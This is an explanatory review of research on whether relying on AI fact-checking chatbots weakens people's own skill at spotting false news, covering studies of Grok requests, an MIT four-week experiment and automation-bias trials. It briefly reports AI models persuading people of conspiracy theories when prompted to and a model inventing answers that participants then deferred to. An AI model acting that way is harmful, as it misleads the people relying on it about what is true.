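# Does relying on AI fact-checking weaken people's own ability to detect deception?

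## What it takes to detect a false claim, and how an AI checker could change it

Everyday AI fact-checking means asking a chatbot whether a headline, image or post is true. The user pastes in a screenshot, types a question or tags a bot under someone else's post, and gets an answer within about a minute. Most chatbots that people use this way are verdict-giving assistants, which state whether the claim is true and usually give reasons. A scaffolding assistant helps users reason for themselves by offering questions, hints or evidence before a verdict or instead of one.

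People who rely on an AI fact-checker may judge news better with it and worse without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) reported roughly this pattern over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. But reading a few hundred well-explained verdicts might instead teach people how checking works. Which outcome to expect depends on what the skill consists of, and "detecting deception" describes it only loosely.

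### Falsehood, deception and the skill of checking

A claim is false when it misdescribes the world. Deception requires a person who tries to make others believe something that he or she thinks is untrue. An uncle who forwards a useless cold remedy can spread a falsehood without trying to deceive anyone, and a campaigner who quotes a correct crime figure from the one bad year in ten can deceive people without saying anything false.

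A checker that answers "true" or "false" handles the uncle's message better than the campaigner's. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found some evidence of this difference on X (formerly Twitter). X has a chatbot, Grok, which replies publicly when a user tags it under a post, and Community Notes, which are short corrections that volunteers write and rate. Some posts that Grok had judged true carried a Community Note calling them misleading. In 37.4% of those notes, the volunteers objected to framing, missing context, stale information or side details but didn't dispute the central claim, so they and Grok could both be right.

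Most experiments on AI and misinformation test whether people can tell real items from fake ones. That is probably better than testing whether they can tell when someone is lying, because people are very bad at judging dishonesty from a message or a speaker's manner. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges who had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They correctly identified 61% of truthful statements but only 47% of lies.

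Outside the laboratory, people do catch liars, but rarely from their behavior alone. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the event. Hardly any had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time.

Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading*, watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study it, and were often fooled by a professional look or an official-sounding name. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new tabs and looked up who was behind the site. They read less of the original page but reached better conclusions in less time.

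Much of the usable skill in detecting false claims lies in noticing that something needs checking, finding relevant sources, and weighing them against each other. An AI checker takes over the finding and most of the weighing. The user still has to notice what needs checking, since tools like Grok mostly run only when someone asks.

Wack and Warren have the most direct evidence on how well people notice false claims, from 47,899 requests to Grok in January and February 2026. Among the doubted posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Whether people's suspicion was better than chance depends on how common false posts are in general. If nine in ten posts on X were accurate, doubting a set of posts that was half false would show that people were fairly good at spotting false ones. Wack and Warren's automated coding classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as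 containing no question, but leaving those out barely changed the result.

### How people use AI to check claims

A minority of US adults get news from AI chatbots, but the share is growing. According to survey results from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before, and 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). A smaller share used chatbots to check claims about the midterm elections. Pew found that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that group, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, according to a local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).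 That is just under 6% of adults, and the 71% figure is based on 427 respondents.

The picture abroad is similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents across the countries surveyed used chatbots for news weekly. Across 45 markets, a third of the users had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was. In 27 markets where 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is fewer than half of the users. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate their good habits.

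Requests to bots on X are public, so they show what people do as well as what they say in surveys. Renault and colleagues found 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI search service with its own bot on X, between February and September 2025. *@Grok Is This True?*, an earlier version of the same preprint, reported that such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The practice did not fade. Wack and Warren's 47,899 requests were a one-in-ten sample of messages to Grok containing a few stock phrases such as "is this true", which implies close to half a million such messages in two months.

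Large totals can hide light use by each person. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, the bot's first months on the platform, and classed 17.8% of the prompts as attempts to verify something. They found that 76.8% of users called on Grok exactly once, though they drew only a sample of Grok's replies, so some of those users probably asked again outside it. Even so, the typical user in the data was trying Grok out, and one question to a chatbot will not weaken anyone's judgement. Studies of whether people lose skill should therefore look at heavy users.

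On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers had rated, Renault and colleagues found that Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time, so on this sample Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. Its 42% rate of disagreement is not an error rate, because no checker could agree with all the fact-checkers when they disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten.

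Chatbots have improved since Grok-3, a 2025 model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The average score was 88.1%, and four of the six passed 90%. Scores fell by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. They fell much further when the question contained a subtle falsehood. Models that had scored 88 to 96% on sound questions dropped to between 19 and 70%, and the weakest accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Someone who half-believes a false story is likely to include the falsehood when asking about it.

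Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported less encouraging results. From February 2026 its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims the charity was about to debunk, and in five months they logged 39 major errors. Many involved images or videos. Grok, for instance, said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used a developer channel and supplied links to posts instead of the image files, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. The 39 errors don't give an error rate, and they come from claims that were hard or new enough for a fact-checker to take on. Requests to check images or videos are also a small share of the total on X, where Wack and Warren found that about 5% of answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic, while 89.8%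 asked about a stated fact.

When chatbots fail, they mostly fail at the same step as people do. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the errors to retrieval, meaning the chatbot found the wrong source or none. When given the right source, it nearly always drew the right answer. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar result on a harder test. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to match the rating, one of six possible ratings, that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Working from memory, the models scored between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When given summaries of the relevant fact-checks, the best model scored 0.90.

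### Measuring the skill

To tell whether someone has become worse at judging news, researchers usually measure discernment, which is how well a person separates true claims from false ones. It is often calculated as belief in true items minus belief in false items, so a person who believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones scores 0.40.

Signal detection theory splits performance into two parts, sensitivity and response bias. The theory assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of fakeness. Fake items give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap, so the reader has to pick a cutoff and call everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average fake item and the average real one, in standard deviations. It measures how well someone tells true from false, separate from any general leaning towards calling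 things real or fake. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff and measures that leaning.

Both come from two proportions. Let H be the share of fake items that a person calls fake, and F the share of real items that the same person calls fake. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. A person's c is positive if they lean towards answering "real" and negative if they lean towards "fake".

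Someone who starts with H = 0.70 and F = 0.30 has a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of 0. Suppose the same person catches only 45% of fakes some weeks later. Their d′ could have fallen, meaning they have become worse at telling fakes from true claims, or their c could have risen, meaning they have become more reluctant to call a claim fake.

| | Fakes called fake (H) | Real items called fake (F) | Accuracy on real items | Discernment (H − F) | d′ | c |
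|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Sensitivity has dropped | 0.45 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Only the bias has moved | 0.45 | 0.12 | 88% | 0.33 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

With H at 0.45, if F stays at 0.30, d′ falls to about 0.40, and the person has become worse at telling fake from real. If d′ is unchanged, F falls to about 0.12. This person tells the two apart as well as before but has become more trusting, so they miss more fakes and get 88% of real items right, up from 70%. A headline result such as "after using AI, people missed more fake news" is consistent with either case, and accuracy on real items shows which one occurred.

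In the bottom row, the simple discernment score falls from 0.40 to 0.33, even though the person's ability to tell fake from real is assumed to be unchanged. Overall accuracy, with equal numbers of real and fake items, also falls, from 70% to 66.5%. A small fall in either score may therefore reflect a change in attitude rather than a loss of skill.

Leanings differ from task to task, which is another reason to report them. Applying the same formulas to Bond and DePaulo's averages for lie detection gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.18, which indicate almost no ability to tell lies from truths and a leaning towards belief. With news, people seem to lean towards disbelief. Wack and Warren cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. For readers with this leaning, a checker that confirms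 accurate stories could do as much good as one that exposes false ones.

### Three harms, and some routes to them

"AI makes people worse at spotting fakes" can mean three things. The most immediate is that people using an AI checker follow its verdict when it is wrong, despite evidence they could have used to judge the claim themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. This can happen without any loss of skill, for example when an excellent judge of headlines is in a hurry.

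People may also do worse just after the AI is taken away. Someone who has spent half an hour reading verdicts may be slow to start thinking again, or may still lean toward judging items fake after the AI has called several in a row fake. These effects could disappear by the next morning.

The most serious possible effect is deskilling, a lasting fall in what a person can do unaided, caused by using a tool. To detect it, researchers need an unaided test, in which people judge new items without the AI, given some time after the last session. The items must be new because people may remember the verdicts on old ones, and the test should measure transfer, the use of what one learned on some claims to judge new ones. Researchers also need a no-AI control group, comparable people who do the same tasks over the same period without the AI, because scores can also fall from boredom or harder items.

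Several mechanisms could produce these harms. Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less because it has usually been right. It is a familiar concern with pilots and, more recently, with doctors who use AI. It leads most directly to following wrong verdicts, and better chatbots could make it worse, because someone whose assistant is right 19 times in 20 has little reason to look for the one error. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside tool, as people do with search engines and satellite navigation. Offloading is often sensible, but it becomes harmful when the tool is missing or mistaken and the person never learned what the tool was handling.

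Lost practice is the most plausible route to lasting harm, because people get better at finding and weighing sources by doing it. Activity on X hints at such a loss. In a working paper reported by the news site Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected what would have happened to Community Notes if Grok had never arrived. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Some volunteers may have stopped checking because a bot now did it. But a projection from three months of earlier data could easily be wrong, and people who take part in Community Notes less often haven't necessarily become less able to check claims.

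An AI checker could improve people's ability to detect false claims because people seldom find out when they have believed one. The checker can give them feedback almost immediately (Grok's median delay in Wack and Warren's data was 59 seconds), and a good explanation also shows them how to check a claim. For this to work, users probably have to judge the claim first, so that there is a judgement to correct, and the answer has to show enough of the method for them to copy it. Most of Grok's answers did not show the method, so a user could learn from them which posts were false without learning how to find out. Of those answers, 30.4% named or linked a source, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict.

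## A four-week study of people checking news with a chatbot

If explained verdicts teach people how to check claims, people should get better at judging new items alone. Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested this over a month. In three sessions, 67 people discussed news items with a chatbot and also judged items without it. They did much better with the chatbot. Their unaided performance did not improve over the month, and on one of the two unaided tests it got clearly worse.

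The researchers modelled their chatbot on one that had talked people out of conspiracy theories. Those earlier conversations changed beliefs for at least two months, so it was reasonable to hope that such conversations might also teach people something.

### Changing someone's mind about one claim

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then spent about eight minutes in a three-round conversation with the model, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief. A control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Everyone then rated their statement again.

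In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more in the persuasion group than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Ratings from the first experiment's participants ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from their ratings right after the conversation.

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern because the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the analysis code and a code-merging error had put stray rows into the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). The corrected files went into the study's public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. The effect looks solid after the corrections. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the article, but belief still falls by about 20%, and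 the effect is still there at two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 people to find out why these conversations work, changing one feature at a time. Belief fell about as much when the AI set out to inform rather than persuade, when its answers were half as long, and when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, which shrank the fall from 10.9 points to 3.8. A single tailored message, with no conversation, kept an estimated 79%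 of the effect. The experiments could detect only large differences between versions, so warmth or back-and-forth may still add a little.

People change their minds, then, mostly because of counterevidence about the particular belief. Someone who learns that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out has one less reason to doubt the moon landing, but that fact doesn't help them judge a photograph of a riot in San Francisco.

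Some of the change spreads to other beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, participants who had argued with the AI about one theory also lowered their belief in a list of 15 popular conspiracy theories, by about 3 points on average. Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, describes a later experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A debunking conversation reduced that belief, and participants who were initially unfavorable to Jews became more favorable. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which supported the study, calls the reduction durable.

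This spillover may not be transfer, though. A person who had become more doubtful about everything would also give lower ratings to a list of conspiracy theories. That would be a change in response bias (c), which could happen without any gain in sensitivity (d′).

The same method can also persuade people of false claims, which is a more worrying reason to keep belief change and skill apart. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had AI models argue either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation moved belief substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy even rated the AI as more informative. Later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief,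 and a prompt that allowed only accurate information made the false case far less effective. But if the accuracy of people's beliefs afterwards depends on the prompt, the conversation probably isn't training them to tell a good argument from a bad one.

### The chatbot and the sessions

Rani and colleagues adapted the persuasion prompt for news. Their chatbot used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. It searched the web for each headline and was told to look for signs that the picture was AI-generated, such as strange hands or inconsistent lighting. It was supposed to acknowledge the user's reasoning, present evidence, and persuade the user of the right answer if they had started with the wrong one.

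The news items were headline-image pairs from MiRAGeNews, a dataset of real news photographs and AI-generated imitations. One real pair showed the wreckage of T.W.A. Flight 800, which investigators had assembled in a hangar on Long Island in 1997. One fake pair showed violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage. The researchers drew 55 items at random, ran them through the chatbot, and threw out the six it got wrong.

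The chatbot was therefore right on all 49 remaining items. This makes some sense in a study of learning, because nobody was taught a wrong answer. But the study can't measure automation bias, since users never had a wrong verdict to resist. It also makes the chatbot look better than it would in ordinary use and gives users a strong reason to trust it.

The researchers recruited 105 adults in the US and the UK through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Twenty-eight dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67 people with an average age of 40. They took part in sessions of about 40 minutes at weeks 0, 2 and 4.

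Each session had the same three phases. Before AI, participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were. With AI, they discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. After AI, they judged four new items alone. (The later sessions also brought back two items from the previous session, which the researchers left out of the main analysis.)

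So every session included two unaided tests. People took the after-AI test minutes after they stopped talking to the chatbot. At weeks 2 and 4, they took the before-AI test two weeks after their last conversation with it. Deskilling is a lasting loss, so it should appear in the before-AI test. The after-AI test would also pick up effects that wear off by the next day.

### What happened to accuracy

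With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. The gain was 22.4 points at week 0, 15.3 at week 2 and 26.1 at week 4. Users who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and users who started with the right one kept it in 99%. These figures work out to people getting roughly 73% of items right alone and 94% after talking to the chatbot.

The unaided results are less clear-cut. Rani and colleagues reported the interval in the top row of this table. The other intervals and the separate changes for fake and real items follow from the slopes and standard errors they gave.

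| Unaided test | Change from week 0 to week 4, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, all items | −6.8 | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| After AI, all items | −15.3 | about −24 to −7 |
| After AI, fake items only | about −26 | about −37 to −15 |
| After AI, real items only | about −3 | about −15 to +9 |

The study's headline result, a fall of 15.3 points, comes entirely from the after-AI test. This fall was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and nearly all of it came from fakes. The before-AI fall of 6.8 points was not significant (p = 0.127). At week 2, returning participants scored 3.4 points higher than at the start, which doesn't look like a loss that builds up with each session.

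Rani and colleagues concluded that people partly recovered between sessions. That is probably right, but the evidence is thin. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and if we treat the two tests as independent, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in six. The study doesn't provide good evidence of a lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out one as big as the immediate loss either, because the interval for the before-AI test extends down to −15.3.

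### Whether the fall shows a loss of skill

Greater trust can't easily explain the whole decline in this study, although people who miss more fakes may only have become more trusting.

Suppose that after the first session people caught 75% of fakes and wrongly called 25% of real items fake, which gives a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. A 26-point fall leaves them catching 49% of fakes. If they had only become more inclined to call items real, with d′ still at 1.35, they would now call only about 8% of real items fake, raising their accuracy on real items from 75% to about 92%. In the study, the estimated change in that accuracy was a small fall, and the top of its interval was a gain of 9 points, well short of the 17 points this would require. With the actual changes, d′ in this example drops to about 0.56 and c rises to about 0.30, meaning that people became both worse at telling real from fake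 and more inclined to call items real.

The starting figures are invented. The argument is weaker if people already recognised nine in ten real items after the first session, because that would have left little room for improvement. Sensitivity on the after-AI test still seems likely to have dropped somewhat.

A drop in d′ doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill, because d′ measures how well people did on one occasion, and a bored expert will have a low d′ too. The study had no control group, so we can't know how 67 people would have done by their third session if they had judged the same pictures without the chatbot. Rani and colleagues list this as a limitation and say future work should make the comparison.

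Fatigue could explain a good part of the fall. The after-AI items came last in each session, after about 36 exchanges with the chatbot. Participants were presumably tired at week 0 too, so fatigue explains the decline only if it got worse from session to session. It may well have, since by week 4 these paid participants were doing a repetitive 40-minute task for the third time. Some may have stopped looking closely and answered "real" unless something looked obviously wrong, which would hurt accuracy on fakes and leave accuracy on real items about the same. Rani and colleagues attribute the steeper after-AI decline at least partly to "short-term dependency or cognitive fatigue".

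Another weakness is that the study's statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items. If the fakes that people judged after AI use at week 4 happened to be more convincing than those at week 0, accuracy would have fallen even if no one's ability had changed. With only 49 items spread over three sessions, two or three unusually convincing fakes might be enough to lower accuracy.

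The amount of data is also smaller than it sounds. The reported test statistics imply about 660 after-AI judgements once the researchers had removed items that participants remembered seeing elsewhere. That is about 220 per session, or just over three per person, and only about half of them concerned fakes. (The paper also gives a total of 1,512 ratings per phase, which is hard to square with the design: 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce 804.)

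Each participant also had only twelve conversations in a month, and the sessions took about two hours altogether, including tests. That can't have replaced much of anyone's ordinary practice at judging news. If the chatbot did cause the fall, it more likely did so by making people put in less effort, or become more trusting, just after using it. That would be harmful, and perhaps common among people who scroll on after asking a chatbot about one post, but it wouldn't be deskilling.

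The study may also have missed some learning. Professional fact-checkers rely on looking things up elsewhere, but in the unaided tests participants judged a headline and a picture, and the chatbot's prompt said that users were "not able to look up information". Several participants said they had learned to check other sources. One of them, P17, had complained at week 0 that the chatbot didn't cite its sources, but by week 4 credited it with teaching the habit of "cross-referencing many credible sources". If P17 had picked up that habit, the tests were unlikely to detect it.

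### Which conversations went with better judgement

Some conversations gave users little to learn from. In one example from Rani and colleagues, the user was 60% confident, correctly, that an item about the World Economic Forum was fake. Its headline described the forum's meeting in Davos as a gathering of the world's wealthiest to discuss "further exploitation of global financial systems". The user asked who ran the forum, how rich its founder was and whether it had a political motive. The chatbot replied with polite descriptions of the organisation and its good works, but never pointed out anything wrong with the picture or said where such a headline might have come from. The user finished 75% confident that the item was fake.

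The researchers had an AI model label each conversation for 21 possible moves by the chatbot, such as asking guiding questions or playing devil's advocate, and correlated the presence of each move with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy while people were using the AI (r = −0.18) and with higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). Follow-up questions that probed the user's answers showed a similar but weaker pattern. Asking users how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42).

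This result is only weak evidence that people are better off with a chatbot that makes them work a bit harder. Guiding questions appeared in 40 cases, reported as 83.3% of the total, so there were only 48 observations, and the finding depends on comparing those 40 cases with the 8 that had no guiding questions. With a sample that size, a correlation of 0.29 has a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.53. Comparing 21 moves with three accuracy scores also allows up to 63 correlations, of which about three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

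It is also unclear whether the chatbot's guiding questions made people more accurate or accurate people got more questions. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with people's accuracy *before* they talked to the AI (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the questions in earlier sessions. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at judging news, perhaps because they gave it less to correct. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to get more or fewer questions, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Experiments that do assign people to assistants that ask questions give much better evidence of the questions' effect.

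The researchers also counted keywords in the conversations. Signs that users agreed with the chatbot rose from 20.9% at week 0 to 28.5% at week 4, which Rani and colleagues interpret as growing reliance. They may be right, but the list of agreement words includes "yes" and "okay", and people who have found a chatbot right every time have good reason to agree with it sooner. By the same method, users' questions and challenges also rose, from 12.8% to 15.6%.

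### What the participants thought they had learned

At weeks 0 and 4, participants answered open questions about whether the AI had taught them to identify false information and how they had been thinking while they talked to it. The researchers compared each person's two sets of answers and sorted the 67 participants into five groups. The largest, with 18 people, were "progressive learners" such as P17, who was sceptical of the chatbot at first but came to believe that it was teaching them something. Another 15 stayed self-reliant, and 12 stayed positive about the chatbot. Eight "growing skeptics" became more critical of it. The remaining 14 were "dependency developers", who the researchers say moved from active judgement to passive acceptance.

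Rani and colleagues say that the 18 progressive learners felt their skills improving while their performance declined. That would be important, because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to correct it. But the decline is an average over all 67 participants, and each person gave only about three usable after-AI answers per session, which is too few to show much about whether these 18 got worse. It's plausible that they were overconfident, but the study doesn't establish it.

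The researchers seem to have sorted participants loosely. The five groups add up to exactly 67, so each person should be in only one, but P48 and P6 each appear in two. The researchers quote P48 as an example of a growing skeptic and then use the same remarks as their example of a dependency developer. At week 0, P48 said that the chatbot had offered useful ideas. At week 4, P48 reported having been "fairly passive in this process, while the AI chatbot fact-checked the stories", which can be read as criticism of the chatbot or as an admission of dependence. P48 is also the only person they quote for the dependency group. P6 appears among both the growing skeptics and the self-reliant.

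P48's remark is still useful because it describes cognitive offloading by someone who noticed themselves doing it. But it can't support a claim that one participant in five became dependent.

### How MIT and the press described the study

Most of the coverage came in June 2026, and much of it reported a fall on one test as a general loss of ability. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* put the decline at 15 percentage points "compared to before the study started". This is wrong because the 15-point figure compares scores just after AI use at week 4 with scores just after AI use at week 0, when people had already had a first session with the chatbot. The before-AI test gives the comparison with people's ability before the study, and scores on it fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the first session briefly raised people's scores on the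 new items, some of the 15-point fall could be the absence of that boost at week 4.

The story also repeated that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving as they got worse, and it quoted P48 as an example of the dependency developers.

The paper's abstract makes this misreading easy. It reports the 15.3% decline on unassisted new items but doesn't mention that people had just been using the AI, or that the test taken before using the AI showed no significant decline. It also says that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". The title is closer to the results because it claims only that the conversations build no lasting discernment skills.

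Other reports linked the harm to how much people relied on AI. Mansoor, in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, wrote that participants became worse at spotting misinformation when they relied on the assistants too much. Cramer, in *AI's impact on cognitive ability*, wrote that the more people let AI do the thinking, the less capable they are on their own. Both claims may be true, but the fall in this study can't show what heavier reliance does, because everyone had the same three sessions and the researchers didn't assign some people to rely on the chatbot more than others.

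MIT Media Lab's own summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, is more careful about the main result, specifying that performance declined immediately after AI use and that people on average failed to improve. But it also says that some people got worse the more they used chatbots, and it presents the link between guiding questions and better unaided judgement as a key pattern without mentioning how few observations it was based on. Valdemar Danry, one of the two lead authors, went further in the MIT News story, saying that AIs which "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at getting people to learn. He may be right, but every participant in this study used the same chatbot with the same prompt, so the study did not compare the two kinds of AI.

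## How an AI verdict changes judgement while it is in view

The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' study was never wrong, so participants had no AI mistakes to catch. Real AI checkers do make mistakes, and several larger experiments have tested how people respond to them. Participants who had AI help could see the verdict, or open it with a click, while they answered. None of these experiments measured skill after the AI was removed, so they provide evidence about automation bias but not about deskilling.

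### Political headlines with a verdict attached

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test, in which 2,159 Americans saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, could click to see it, or saw a fact-check written by a person.

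The March 2023 version of ChatGPT was much better at identifying false headlines than true ones. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other two. It labelled only three of the 20 true headlines as true and four as false, and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

Seeing these answers did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +0.9. The group that could click for the answer scored almost the same as the control group. When DeVerna and colleagues sorted the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict, the only significant changes in belief were harmful. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines on which it gave an uncertain verdict rose by 9.1 points. Readers may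 have taken "I can't confirm this" as a sign that a headline might be true, because ChatGPT had labelled so many others false, but the 9.1-point rise is based on just two headlines.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. This doesn't show that readers trust people more than machines, since the researchers never told this group who had written the checks. Each check opened by stating plainly that the claim was true or false, and went on to comment on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT had hedged on most of the true headlines, which is where the human checks did their good. (The researchers also added this group a year later, at the request of reviewers, so they did not assign people at random between it and the others.)

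Among people who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a handful. Belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly flagged was 29 points higher when people had opened the check than when they hadn't. The check probably didn't cause this. People may have clicked mainly on stories they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the answer.

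AI checkers have become much better at confirming true stories. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, and searched the web. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each with its own list of news outlets and a matching political persona. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second. Across the two versions, the chatbots got 80% to 91% of true headlines right and 85% to 91% of false ones.

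| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, true headlines (first / second experiment) | Change in trust, false headlines (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, readers' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict, so they seem to have had little idea which verdicts to doubt. They were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true. Their ratings then shifted about three-fifths as much as they did after a correct verdict in the first experiment, and about a third as much in the second. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so some of the shift may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

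The chatbot's politics mattered little. In the first experiment, when the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, readers' trust in the headline rose less if both the chatbot and the headline were far from their views. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. Most people still picked a chatbot that shared their politics when they could choose (89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives).

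### Fewer people say "I don't know"

DeVerna and colleagues made people answer yes or no. Outside an experiment, someone who sees a shocking story can also decide that they don't know yet, which is often the best answer while the news is still breaking.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how having an AI available affects that willingness. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any of them blank. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that their AI model would make up answers, and almost all of its answers were wrong.

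In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 6%. In the other four, when no money was at stake, people without the AI declined between 17% and 44%, and people with it between 1% and 3%. It made little difference whether people had to request the advice or saw it automatically. People with the AI got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI averaged 75.9 out of 100, and people without it averaged 29.6.

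Deferring to the AI may still have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and anyone whose chatbot is normally good at film trivia has a decent reason to trust it. The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of harm. A net 18 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed. As the researchers acknowledge, no one has yet tested whether "I don't know" disappears as completely when the AI is usually right.

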